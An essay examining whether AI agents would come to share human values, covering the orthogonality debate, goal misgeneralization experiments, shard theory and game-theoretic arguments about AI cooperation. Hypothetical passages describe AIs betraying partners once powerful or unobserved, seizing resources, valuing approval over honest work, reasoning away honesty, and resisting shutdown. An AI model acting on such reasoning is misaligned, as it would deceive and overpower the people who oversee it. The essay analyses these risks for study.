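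Early findings seemed to favour internalism. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths in secure institutions did not distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting people, from conventions, such as not talking in class. This suggested that they didn't really grasp what makes something morally wrong. But they treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, and people might do the same to impress those who decide on their release.

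In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues reduced that temptation by telling prisoners in advance how many acts on a list most people considered morally wrong, so rating everything as wrong no longer helped. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they identified the acts most people considered wrong. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues had found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. Later reviews found a small link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

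None of this refutes internalism, because an internalist can say that psychopaths use "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. That dispute over the word hardly matters for AI. The research suggests that a mind can be about as good as most people at identifying what others consider wrong, while being much less moved by it. Psychopaths are still human, though, with human pleasures and fears, and they grew up among people who tried to teach them right from wrong. An AI might lack moral concern more completely, or might acquire it through a kind of training that no human child receives.

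### Could an outsider learn what counts as cruel?

The argument so far is based on the assumption that an agent can predict moral judgements without sharing the concerns behind them. John McDowell, one of the anti-Humeans, gave a reason to doubt this. He was responding to philosophers who had proposed splitting a concept like "cruel" into a neutral description of certain acts and a feeling of disapproval towards them. If that were possible, an outsider could learn the description without sharing the disapproval.

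McDowell doubted that any description that leaves out human concerns could pick out which acts are kind or cruel. Pulling a tooth without anaesthetic may be kind if the patient is in agony and none is available. Giving someone an expensive present may be cruel if everyone knows they can't afford to return the favour. Teasing can be affectionate between two friends and vicious when one of them has just lost a job. The acts that count as cruel have little in common apart from how they matter to people who care about suffering and humiliation. Someone who didn't understand that concern could memorise a thousand examples and still not know whether a new act was cruel.

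In a 1981 essay on rule-following, McDowell saw no difficulty in an outsider predicting how a community uses a value term without sharing its admiration for the things the term describes. He doubted that the outsider could do this without even trying to make sense of that admiration. This is weaker than claiming that an outsider must share a community's concern to predict reliably how it will apply a term like "cruel" in new cases. If that stronger claim were true, an AI that made such predictions would have to care about cruelty, and understanding would bring motivation with it.

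McDowell made the stronger claim that virtuous people see a situation in a way that nobody could fully share without being moved to act well. This doesn't show that understanding human values leads an agent to pursue them either, because predicting what a kind person will say may require much less than seeing everything as that person does.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), described an observer who studies a community with unfamiliar values. Williams agreed with McDowell that the observer can't learn the community's concepts by treating them as odd ways of sorting neutral facts, and has to use imagination to grasp their point. But the observer can do this without adopting the community's values. A historian can work out which remarks at an eighteenth-century dinner would have led to a duel, including remarks that no surviving record mentions, while still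 thinking that duelling was idiotic.

The historian does have an advantage over the paperclip agent. Anyone who has felt embarrassed can use that feeling to imagine dishonour, whereas an agent that has only ever wanted paperclips may have nothing similar to draw on. If McDowell is right, a list of neutral features can't substitute for such a feeling.

The agent could instead simulate a person's judgment. It would build a working model of the person, including whatever produces their emotional reactions, and get the model's verdict on each new case. That model, inside the agent, would respond to cruelty much as people do, but the agent could use the verdict for any purpose. Ordinary chess programs do something similar on a small scale. To predict a reply, the program works out which move would be best for its opponent, then uses that prediction to try to beat the opponent. It has to represent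 the opponent's goal accurately, but doing so never makes the program pursue that goal.

McDowell's argument suggests that a very good predictor of moral judgements would contain something that works like human concern, rather than just using superficial features. The language models described in the previous section, which coped badly with slightly reworded moral scenarios, may have been relying on such features. Simulated concern makes it easier to imagine an AI coming to care, since training could connect that concern to the AI's own choices. Children may pick up some of their values in this way, by predicting how others will react and letting the prediction guide them. But something has to make that connection, and it doesn't have to lead to caring, since a swindler can vividly imagine a victim's feelings and use them to cheat the victim.

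### Would a superintelligence think better of its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people warn that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean *general* intelligence that exceeds human ability in nearly every area. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. Ethics is one of the areas in which people think, so a generally superintelligent agent should be better than people at reflecting on its goals, and might well revise them.

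Müller and Cannon reply to the possible objection that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough on its own. They argue that a dangerous agent would have to think beyond its original task. A chess program that considers only moves on the board threatens nobody. It becomes a threat when it realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that has thoughts like these but never considers that some things matter more than winning at Go. They see no good reason why a program that can widen its view enough to plan a bank robbery should not also consider ethics.

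In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could have such thoughts, but he distinguishes being able to *consider* a claim from coming to *accept* it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Whether the Go program accepts that "killing all humans has negative utility" depends on what "utility" means. If it means games won, and the killing does not change the number of wins, the claim is false. If it means pleasure minus suffering, the program may well accept the claim but reply "Yes, but so what".

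An agent needs a standard to compare goals, and Häggström argues that it would use the goal it already has. A paperclip agent that wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep its present goal. It might give that goal up in unusual circumstances, for example if a stronger AI promised it a huge number of paperclips in return. But it would then be changing its goal to get more paperclips, not because of moral insight.

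Müller and Cannon point out that humans do revise their goals, and that a person brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. But such a person would also want company, comfort and something interesting to do, and could judge the counting by those other desires. The paperclip agent has no other desire to judge its goal by. Their example is more relevant to an AI whose training has left it with several competing goals. That AI would have to settle the conflicts somehow, and the result would depend on what those goals were.

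Müller and Cannon also consider the possibility that an AI might see that its goal is wrong and have no motivation to change. They doubt that an agent can have this insight without the motivation, and ask whether an AI with no motivation would be dangerous at all. But an AI can lack moral motivation and still be highly motivated to pursue its goal, as the paperclip agent is to make paperclips. Müller and Cannon accept that powerful instrumental AI could do great damage, and allow that their argument may contain a mistake.

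When asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal, Häggström answered that an agent that switched goals for this reason was never a pure paperclip maximiser. He admits that this answer assumes a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which is part of what is in dispute.

He says his position would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls the combination a "tall order". The last condition goes well beyond ordinary internalism, because it requires moral motivation to override every other desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers seem to agree that moral motivation doesn't ordinarily do this. A superintelligence might lack the weakness of will that often defeats moral motivation in people,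 but strength of will doesn't determine which of two conflicting desires is stronger.

Even if all three conditions held, the agent would end up with the correct values, which might not be human ones. Häggström takes an example from Bostrom in which the moral truth is that only pleasure matters. An AI that acted on this truth would have reason to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested that if humans could choose the AI's values, they might devote almost all of the accessible universe to this and keep the Milky Way for themselves, but an AI compelled to do what was objectively best would have no reason to leave them the galaxy.

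## Can something wanted as a means become wanted for itself?

An agent might come to want new things for their own sake without judging that they are worth wanting. People often take up an activity for what it brings them and continue after it stops bringing them anything. If AI systems change in this way, the paperclip agent's instrumental values, such as its concern for a trusted supplier, could become final ones, and the agent would have several final goals as a result of pursuing one simple goal.

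### How people come to love the means

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill argued that people first want money only for what it will buy, but some come to want to have it more than they want to spend it. This desire can keep growing while their other desires fade. Mill explained the change by association. Money has accompanied satisfied desires so often that having it becomes pleasant in itself. He thought the love of virtue grows in the same way. Someone first behaves well to gain pleasure or avoid pain, and eventually wants to behave well for its own sake.

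Mill also believed that people desire nothing except happiness, so he described the miser's money as having become part of the miser's happiness. G. E. Moore, in a chapter called *Hedonism*, thought this was a glaring contradiction, because Mill had admitted that people want money for itself. Either way, the miser no longer wants money only as a means. Mill described a second process, in which people may keep pursuing a purpose they no longer enjoy once the habit is strong enough.

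In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives in general become independent of the needs they grew out of. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living becomes a rich banker and still longs for the sea. A craftsman can't bring himself to do slipshod work, even when it would pay better. A mother who never wanted her baby looks after him at first because she fears the law and the neighbours, but she comes to love him and stands by him when he grows up to be a criminal.

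Allport also cited experiments on rats. Those that had learned a task only because they were hungry often performed it when full. Others kept using a long path for a time after learning a short one. An experimenter put an irritating coating on rats' ears, and a month later the rats still cleaned their ears very often, although a microscope showed no irritation. These results show that behaviour can outlast its original reason for a while, but not that the rats had come to want it for its own sake.

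The psychologist William McDougall had raised an objection to this kind of theory. If using a means turns it into a motive, people's most practised skills should motivate them most, but adults rarely feel driven to walk or get dressed. Allport answered that only skills people haven't perfected become motives. Toddlers walk for the sake of walking until it becomes automatic, while art, science and love can motivate people for life because nobody perfects them. If Allport is right, many means never become ends, and we need a further theory to predict which ones do.

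Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* makes a similar argument about evolution. Natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, and an organism that wanted only to spread its genes is possible in principle. It would eat even without an appetite, because it would know that starving organisms don't reproduce. Yudkowsky argues that evolution never produced one because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. Early animals couldn't work out that eating fat would help them survive the winter and have offspring, so evolution made fat taste good. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get things they already found rewarding. People therefore want sweet food, children, status and music whether or not these lead to more descendants.

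Evolution differs from the miser's case, because no human started out wanting to spread genes and then drifted towards wanting food. It is more like AI training, in which developers select for one thing and the system may end up pursuing other things that tended to accompany it. Evolution shows that a single criterion can give rise to many final values. But it is only one case, and part of Yudkowsky's explanation is that early brains planned poorly. An AI that can already plan well when its training begins may not need a separate desire for each useful thing.

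### How a key gains value

The closest machine counterpart to Mill's association is *temporal-difference learning*, a way of learning a value function from experience. Each time the learner moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it corrects its estimate of how much reward $s$ leads to:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets compares what the learner expects now with what it expected a moment ago. The number $\alpha$ sets how large a correction the learner makes, and $\gamma$ sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward.

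Suppose an agent has to find a key and then open a chest, which earns a reward of 1. The key itself earns nothing. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 1, and let every estimate start at 0. On the first attempt, finding the key changes nothing, because the agent does not yet expect anything from having one. Opening the chest then raises the value of holding a key:

$$V(\text{key}) = 0 + 0.5\,(1 + 0 - 0) = 0.5$$

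On the second attempt, finding the key is already an improvement, so value passes one step further back, to searching for a key:

$$V(\text{search}) = 0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.5 - 0) = 0.25$$

The agent has never received a reward for a key, but it has learned to value having one and looking for one.

Now suppose the agent's estimate of a key's value has climbed to 0.8 and someone removes the chests. The estimate is a prediction, so if the agent is still learning, it lowers the estimate to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 as it discovers that keys lead to nothing. If training has ended, the estimate stays at 0.8. This matters because developers commonly train a network, fix its internal settings and then put it to use.

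A network with fixed settings can still respond to changes in its input. AlphaZero, which had trained on a vast number of positions, gave up its queen when the queen no longer affected the result. An agent is most likely to keep pursuing a means that has stopped being useful if its training never included a case where that means was useless.

### Agents that collect too many keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a maze game called Keys and Chests that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. They then tested the agent, with no further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

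Half of the keys were now useless, but the agent routinely went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible and visit chests occasionally. They suggest this goal was easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it opened chests.

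The agent had never seen a spare key, so it may have still expected every key to open a chest rather than come to want keys for themselves. If an agent that could still learn wanted keys only to open chests, it would stop collecting spare ones once it learned that they open nothing. Nobody could test this agent that way because it was no longer learning.

The agent may not have had a single goal. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end. Then they let the agent pass through the wall. The part of the system that estimates value gave its highest scores to positions just before the wall, but the part that chooses moves kept moving the agent through the wall, all 114 times it got there. It is hard to say whether the agent wanted to reach the wall or to go past it.

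Later experiments show that the variety of the training mazes strongly affects which goal an agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents mostly in mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, and tested them in mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, the agents pursued keys too much unless about 10% of the training mazes were of the second kind. Rare exceptions have so little effect because they barely change the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the wrong goal lowers the score in only one maze in 1,000, an agent pursuing that goal loses at most 0.001 on average, which training may never correct.

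The same team had a program choose the training mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score. When the program could calculate that best score exactly, its most flexible version led agents to the right goal even when only one maze in 100,000 originally separated the two goals. When it had to estimate the best score from past attempts, that version did worse in Keys and Chests than choosing mazes at random.

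*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports a similar result from a game in which agents collect apples and shields, and each shield can destroy only one monster. Agents trained only on 25-step games collected too many shields and too few apples in longer games. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced times with no monsters left, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the longest games.

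A language model can show a milder version of the effect without any training on the game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, had to find its way to a goal square on a map. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Perhaps it had learned from human writing that keys tend to matter. But the model could see the whole map, and it ignored the useless key in most runs, so this looks more like a distraction than a final value.

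These experiments give little support to the idea that agents would acquire more final values in this way as they become more capable. Varied training makes an agent more capable but also exposes it to cases in which a means has stopped being useful.

### When an AI adopts other people's means

An AI can also come to want as an end something that people want as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that learns Alice's preferences from her choices and sees her pick vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

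A common method of learning from choices can't distinguish what people want as a means from what they want for its own sake. People compare pairs of short clips of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the method assumes they judge only what happens in each clip. But they may prefer a clip in which nothing good happens because it is likely to lead to something good. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people do this and the clips are single steps, the learned reward for each situation equals its value $V$, plus a constant. The AI then treats $V$ as if it were $U$, so it comes to want, for its own sake, everything that people find useful.

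Even a small mix-up of this kind can do a lot of damage. Their example works like this story, in which the numbers are invented. A chance to hold a party comes up one day in 100. Preparing takes a day and is unpleasant (−1), and the party is worth 100. Someone who takes every chance gains just under 1 per day on average. Now suppose an AI has learned that a day of preparation is worth 5. By its own measure, it gets 5 per day if it keeps preparing, but only about 1 per day if it holds each party. So it prepares forever, and the person it works for gets −1 every day.

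An AI could acquire many detailed, human-like final values this way. But they would be the wrong ones, because the AI would value the means, such as preparing for a party, rather than the end, such as the party itself. It would be more like Mill's miser than his virtuous person.

### Does reward leave values behind?

*Shard theory*, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner set out in 2022, treats this kind of value formation as normal for humans. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, describes values as influences on decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. For example, a friend's smile triggers reward in someone's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts form a "friendship shard" that affects the person's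 decisions when friends are involved. A mind made up of such shards has many values, all learned by the same process.

Turner applied the idea to AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. It would strengthen a desire for reward only if that desire had already been guiding the robot. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to see that it could press the button itself, but also that doing so would change its motives and that less rubbish would end up in the bin. It therefore leaves the button alone.

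This dispute bears on whether an AI could acquire a rich set of final values. If Turner is right, training can leave an agent wanting several things for themselves. But if training produces an agent that wants only reward, that agent will value rubbish, keys and friendly suppliers only as means of getting it.

Mathematicians have proved that some reinforcement learning methods eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner replies that those proofs require far more exploration than any real agent could do, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A more serious objection is that Turner's argument fits some methods better than others. If an agent predicts how much reward each plan will earn and chooses the plan with the most, reward is clearly its target. Turner later added a note that the essay is about methods that strengthen actions without such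 planning, but that its main lessons probably apply more widely.

Turner also acknowledges that when an agent trains on many tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task could strengthen a desire for reward, while only the mazes strengthen maze-specific skills. In *Fitness-Seekers*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research takes seriously the possibility that training produces agents that seek reward or something close to it.

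Shard theory may also be incomplete as an account of people. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, argues that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences. For example, someone who becomes vegetarian on principle may change what they eat at home, at work and at weddings all at once, without a separate reward in each place.

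### Do useful strategies harden into values?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further and doubts that there is a sharp line between instrumental and final values. He compares values to genes. Some genes, such as those for chlorophyll in plants, hardly ever change, and one could predict a lot about a plant by assuming that its other genes exist to pass those on. But the chlorophyll genes persist because they came early and so much now depends on them that replacing them would be very difficult, not because evolution favors chlorophyll for its own sake. In Ngo's view, people similarly start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them. These strategies become fixed and lead to further strategies. He thinks the useful question is which goals have power over which others.

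This picture appeals to anyone who hopes that pursuing goals makes an agent's values richer, because the agent would develop new values by growing and gaining resources, much as descendants of simple cells became forests.

Critics have pointed out that the idea that means become ends seems to predict too much, since many people do a job for decades without growing to love it. People also sometimes love an activity the first time they try it, without having first wanted it as a means to something else. Another critic compared the process to a research charity that hires staff, who hire more staff, until it is a huge company that pursues profit and good public relations. The company has more goals than the charity did, but if the founders could have pressed a button at the start to keep it to its original purpose, it seems they should have.

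Ngo and the critics disagree about whether an agent can pursue a subgoal without coming to want it partly for itself. Ngo assumes that it can't, just as a company can't hire people without letting them influence its culture. On that assumption, even a careful agent has to accept some new values to get complicated things done. The critics reply that agents often work out a plan directly from a goal, and they see no reason why larger plans should be different. For example, a person who drives to a shop for chocolate and hears that it has sold out just goes home, because they only wanted to go to the shop to get chocolate.

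Limited agents do have a reason to work the way Ngo describes. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with little experience or computing power often achieved more of the true goal when they trained on a substitute for it. Similarly, a craftsman who hates bad work may do better than one who calculates, for each joint, whether the customer will notice. The advantage shrinks as calculation gets easier, so it is strongest for agents with roughly human limits.

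### Would an agent keep a value it no longer needs?

Suppose training has left the paperclip agent with a lasting concern for its old supplier, even though its own machine now makes all the steel it needs. Buying from the supplier uses up resources worth 3 paperclips a week and gains the agent nothing. If the concern amounts to a belief that the supplier is useful, the agent will correct the belief and stop buying.

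But suppose the agent now values the supplier's business for its own sake, as much as it values 10 paperclips a week. It keeps buying from the supplier, because each week it gains the equivalent of 10 paperclips and loses 3. If it could also edit its own values, it would keep this one, because removing it would free up resources worth 3 paperclips a week but lose something it values at 10. It would usually keep its goal of making paperclips for the same reason. The value's accidental origin makes no difference unless the agent also wants its values to be simple or efficient.

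Learning where a value came from need not weaken it either, as the contraception example showed. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky accepts that evolution gave people their taste for novelty and challenge, but sees no reason to give it up.

A real mind may not keep its means and ends separate. Yudkowsky notes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" don't feel like different kinds of belief, even though many people hold the first only because of the second. People have to work out which is which by imagining cases, and they can get it wrong. If nothing in the mind determines whether a value is a means, an agent that reflects on the question may partly decide the answer rather than discover it.

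Two people might learn honesty as children because lying gets them into trouble, then later take jobs in which lying would help a cause they believe in. One might decide that honesty was only ever a way to do good and start to lie, while the other decides that being honest is part of who they are. The first decision is more tempting when honesty obstructs something the person cares about more. An AI might likewise argue itself out of its weaker values, including any human-like ones, when they obstruct its stronger ones.

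### What an AI's history would leave out

Values formed in this way reflect the conditions in which the agent learned. The key-collecting agent liked keys because keys were scarce in its mazes. To acquire human values by the same process, an AI would need a history like a human's in the ways that matter, and it would normally lack several important parts of that history.

The most obvious example is the body. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes surviving long enough to replicate as an organism's final goal, even for a bacterium, and regulating its temperature, acidity and water balance as means to that goal. In animals, such needs became hunger, thirst and pain, and much of human life grew up around them, including shared meals and the care of the sick. A system that runs in a data centre also depends on power and cooling, but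 it may never have had to obtain them for itself, in which case training would have had no such behaviour to reward.

An AI also lacks the history of kinship that helped make humans caring. Siblings share about half of their genetic variation, so genes that led people to help their siblings could spread. Selection for loving parents was even stronger because children are helpless. An AI may have thousands of copies, but it would have no comparable reason to become tender towards weaker ones unless training rewarded it for caring for them.

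Mill thought people could be made virtuous by teaching them to associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain until the habit was firm. Parents have years to do this before a child can gain much by deceiving them, because adults are stronger, know more and often catch children lying. An AI may become better than its trainers at a task while they are still judging its work. If they reward answers that merely look good, the AI may come to value looking good for its own sake.

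People also evolved in groups they could not survive without. Being thrown out could mean death, which helps explain why shame and loneliness hurt even when nothing practical is at stake. A paperclip agent that loses a supplier, by contrast, can look for another. Even human boredom may depend on what was worth exploring for a creature with a short life and limited memory.

An AI's history would contain other things, such as tests, time limits and human ratings. It might come to value passing tests, finishing tasks or receiving approval for their own sake. Some of its values might overlap with human ones, especially if developers deliberately rewarded honesty or patience in many different situations. But then the developers would have taught the AI those values, which would not show that it would have acquired them by pursuing some other goal.

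Developers reward a language model after it has learned from human writing, so a reward could strengthen something close to the human idea of honesty. A system trained only on mazes would have no such idea to strengthen. Turner acknowledges that starting from a language model changes the situation, but he does not analyse how. Human writing is also full of greed, vanity and revenge, so a reward could strengthen those as well. Mill saw the same problem in people. He thought the love of money, power and fame often makes people harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes them a blessing. Since all of these can develop through the same process, he wanted society to cultivate the love of virtue.

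## Would dealing with other agents make an AI fair or kind?

An AI will have to deal with other agents, such as the people who run it, the firms it trades with and other AIs. Some writers think this alone would push any capable agent towards decent behaviour, whatever its goal, because an agent that cheats everyone soon has nobody left to work with.

### Cooperation as a means to almost any goal

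In many dealings, each side does best by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Hall argued in *Ethics for Machines* (2000) that human moral codes evolved partly to solve this problem. In Hall's account, groups tended to prosper if they followed rules that went against their members' immediate interests, and the rules spread as other groups imitated these groups or lost wars to them. Hall expected machines as clever as people to see why agents need such rules, and to be glad to have a conscience instead of looking for ways around it.

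In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of a later book, Hall gives reasons why AIs might even cooperate better than people do. An AI that expects to live indefinitely has more future dealings to lose by cheating, and it would have to hide a misdeed forever. It could also keep track of far more partners than a person can, and show them its code as a guarantee of how it will behave. Hall also cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran tournaments between computer programs that met repeatedly. A simple program called tit-for-tat did well by cooperating at first and then copying its partner's last move.

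The AI researcher Mark Waser made a similar argument in 2008 in reply to Steve Omohundro, who had predicted that AIs would pursue resources as human sociopaths do unless they had explicit goals to the contrary. Waser (2014) recounts in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* that he replied that any agent with enough foresight would realise that ignoring other people's interests works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".

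### What a betrayal costs

The standard model of such dealings is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Two agents each choose to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, an agent scores higher by betraying, whatever the other agent does.

Now suppose that after every round there is a chance $w$ of another, and that one betrayal ends cooperation for good. An agent that always cooperates expects $3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots$, which comes to $3/(1-w)$. An agent that betrays gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good when

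$$\frac{3}{1-w} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{w}{1-w}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

At $w = 0.9$, lasting cooperation is worth 30 and betrayal 14. The strength of Hall's and Waser's argument is that an agent with no concern for its partner still has good reason to cooperate, whether the payoffs are paperclips or anything else.

Repeated dealing doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each agent expects the other to betray, each does best by betraying, and both can go on getting 1 per round indefinitely. Repeated dealing doesn't guarantee fairness either. Suppose the stronger agent announces that it will betray in every third round, and that it will never cooperate again if the weaker one resists. At $w = 0.9$, a weaker agent that faces one of the bad rounds expects about 19 if it accepts this and 10 if it refuses. The threat to stop cooperating can therefore sustain exploitation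 as well as an equal partnership.

### When nobody can punish

Write $T$ for what a betrayal wins, $R$ for the reward from a round of cooperation, and $P$ for what the agent gets in each round after cooperation ends. Cooperation pays when

$$w \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

A more powerful agent may be able to seize more at once, which raises $T$. If a betrayal wins 100 instead of 5, $w$ has to be at least 0.98 for cooperation to be the better choice. At $w = 0.9$, an agent should betray for anything above 21 if it will still get 1 per round afterwards. Even if it will get nothing afterwards, it should betray for anything above 30, because cooperation is worth only 30 to it.

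Power can also raise $P$, because a capable agent has less need of its partner. If it can get 3 per round alone, the threshold rises to 1, so any chance that the dealings will end makes betrayal worthwhile. Secrecy also raises the threshold. With the original payoffs, if the partner notices a betrayal only with probability $q$, cooperation is the better choice when $w \ge 1/(1+q)$. At $w = 0.9$, the agent keeps cooperating only if the partner would notice at least one betrayal in nine.

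Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, object that Waser's villagers might be too weak to threaten the AI. Lincoln Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Joshua Fox argued that how useful kindness is to an agent depends on others' ability to monitor, punish and reward that agent. (This is not the Cannon who wrote with Müller.) According to *Benevolence*, a wiki entry that Fox edited, kindness to humans is useful to an AI only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is.

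Requiring "roughly equal" power for cooperation is probably too strict. A paperclip agent does better by treating a weak supplier well if that supplier has the only steel mill for miles. The agent's incentive to cooperate depends on how much it would lose by betraying its partner, which can be a lot even when the agent is much stronger. But Fox and Shulman's main point stands, because this calculation gives the agent no reason to keep cooperating once it can do better without its partner.

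Hall thinks AIs would always do better by trading with us. According to the law of comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make one of either. You spend eight hours making 64 widgets and swap 12 of them for the eight doohickeys Joe has made in the same time. Compared with making the same goods alone, you save half an hour and Joe saves four hours.

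This calculation compares trading with Joe to leaving him alone. An AI might also be able to take over Joe's workshop and put a copy of itself there. Trading with Joe saves the AI half an hour, enough time to make four widgets, while a copy working Joe's eight hours would make 64. Human traders can't copy themselves, and the law usually stops them from seizing the workshop. Hall concedes that AIs may differ in ability much more than people do, and that an early lead in acquiring resources could remove the pressure to return favours.

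In another answer to Fox and Shulman, Waser argues that many diverse minds do better than a single huge one, so even an AI that nobody can threaten will *eventually* have more reason to be sociable than not. Even if that is right, the AI might get its diversity from varied copies of itself. Waser also concedes that a poorly designed AI could behave like a sociopath "for long enough to be a problem". He recommends giving AIs moral emotions that they cannot edit, including an unwillingness to be without equals. Designers would hardly need to do this if foresight alone made agents moral.

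Fox used the way people treat horses to illustrate the limits of being kind because it is useful. Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. But horses have not become any better at rewarding or punishing people. The movement is growing because some people care about animals for the animals' own sake. This supports the idea that concern can extend to the powerless, but it doesn't explain how an agent with no such concern would acquire it.

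### Could cooperation become a final value?

People sometimes start cooperating for the rewards and later come to value other people's welfare for its own sake. *Benevolence* credits Immanuel Kant with describing this shift, but treats it as unlikely in a very powerful AI, which would have reason to keep its final goals unchanged.

There may be exceptions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI might change its own utility function to cooperate and bargain better. For example, Bostrom describes an agent that adopts honouring its commitments as a final goal.

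Suppose the agent's partners can inspect its goals and will cooperate only if it makes keeping its agreements a permanent final goal. At $w = 0.9$, it expects 30 with their cooperation and 10 without it, so it should accept if it expects to lose less than 20 later by having the new goal. It would then still want to keep its agreements after becoming strong enough to do without its partners, just as the paperclip agent in the previous section could keep a final concern for a supplier it no longer needed.

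If an agent permanently commits to a goal that its partners can verify in its code, cooperation can outlast the balance of power that produced it. But an agent that expects to become dominant soon has more to lose from a permanent commitment, so it would rather wait or offer one that expires. It would also choose the narrowest goal that satisfied its partners, which could leave out anyone unable to inspect its code.

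An agent that edited its values to bargain better might make itself vengeful rather than kinder. Hall points out that the human thirst for revenge works as a kind of commitment. Pursuing an attacker afterwards may do the victim more harm than good, but people are less likely to attack someone they know will retaliate anyway. Hall thinks AIs could avoid becoming vengeful if they had something like a police force or could guarantee their behaviour by letting others read their code.

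### The particular history of human kindness

Human kindness seems to have evolved because it was useful. People who cared about their allies presumably formed alliances more easily, and so had more children. Their descendants now value kindness for its own sake. If AIs also developed among agents who rewarded good behaviour, perhaps they would end up kind too.

Soares (2022) argues against this view in *Niceness is unnatural*, but first gives one piece of evidence for it, that sociopaths have not taken over the human population. People can often tell when a would-be partner doesn't really care about them, so such partners do worse. Sincere concern that others can recognise therefore seems useful, at least among humans.

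Soares replies that there are other ways to win allies. An agent can build up a record of honesty, let others inspect its mind, or merge with a potential ally. Humans can do only the first, so they needed visible kindness more than software might. An agent whose partners can check its plans directly doesn't have to persuade them that it is kind.

Even if AIs won trust by adopting some of their partners' goals, they could do so in many different ways. An agent has to settle how much weight to give the other's goals, how long to stay patient, which kinds of cheating to object to, and how to guard against fakers. Humans settled these questions in a particular environment with a particular kind of brain. Soares notes that power corrupts people, and imagines an AI corrupted by a slightly different type of power in a slightly different way, so that its human partners wouldn't know what to watch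 for.

Reflection could widen the differences. Suppose an AI is considerate when it reasons about a particular person but ruthless when it thinks about strategy in general. If it notices the inconsistency, it might extend its consideration to everyone, or it might decide that the strategic reasoning was right and stop being considerate. Soares compares this to a person who enjoys sneering at outsiders but has a small doubt about it. That person can eventually give up sneering, even though the pleasure is much stronger than the doubt at first. An AI might likewise start with a small doubt about being kind and eventually give up kindness.

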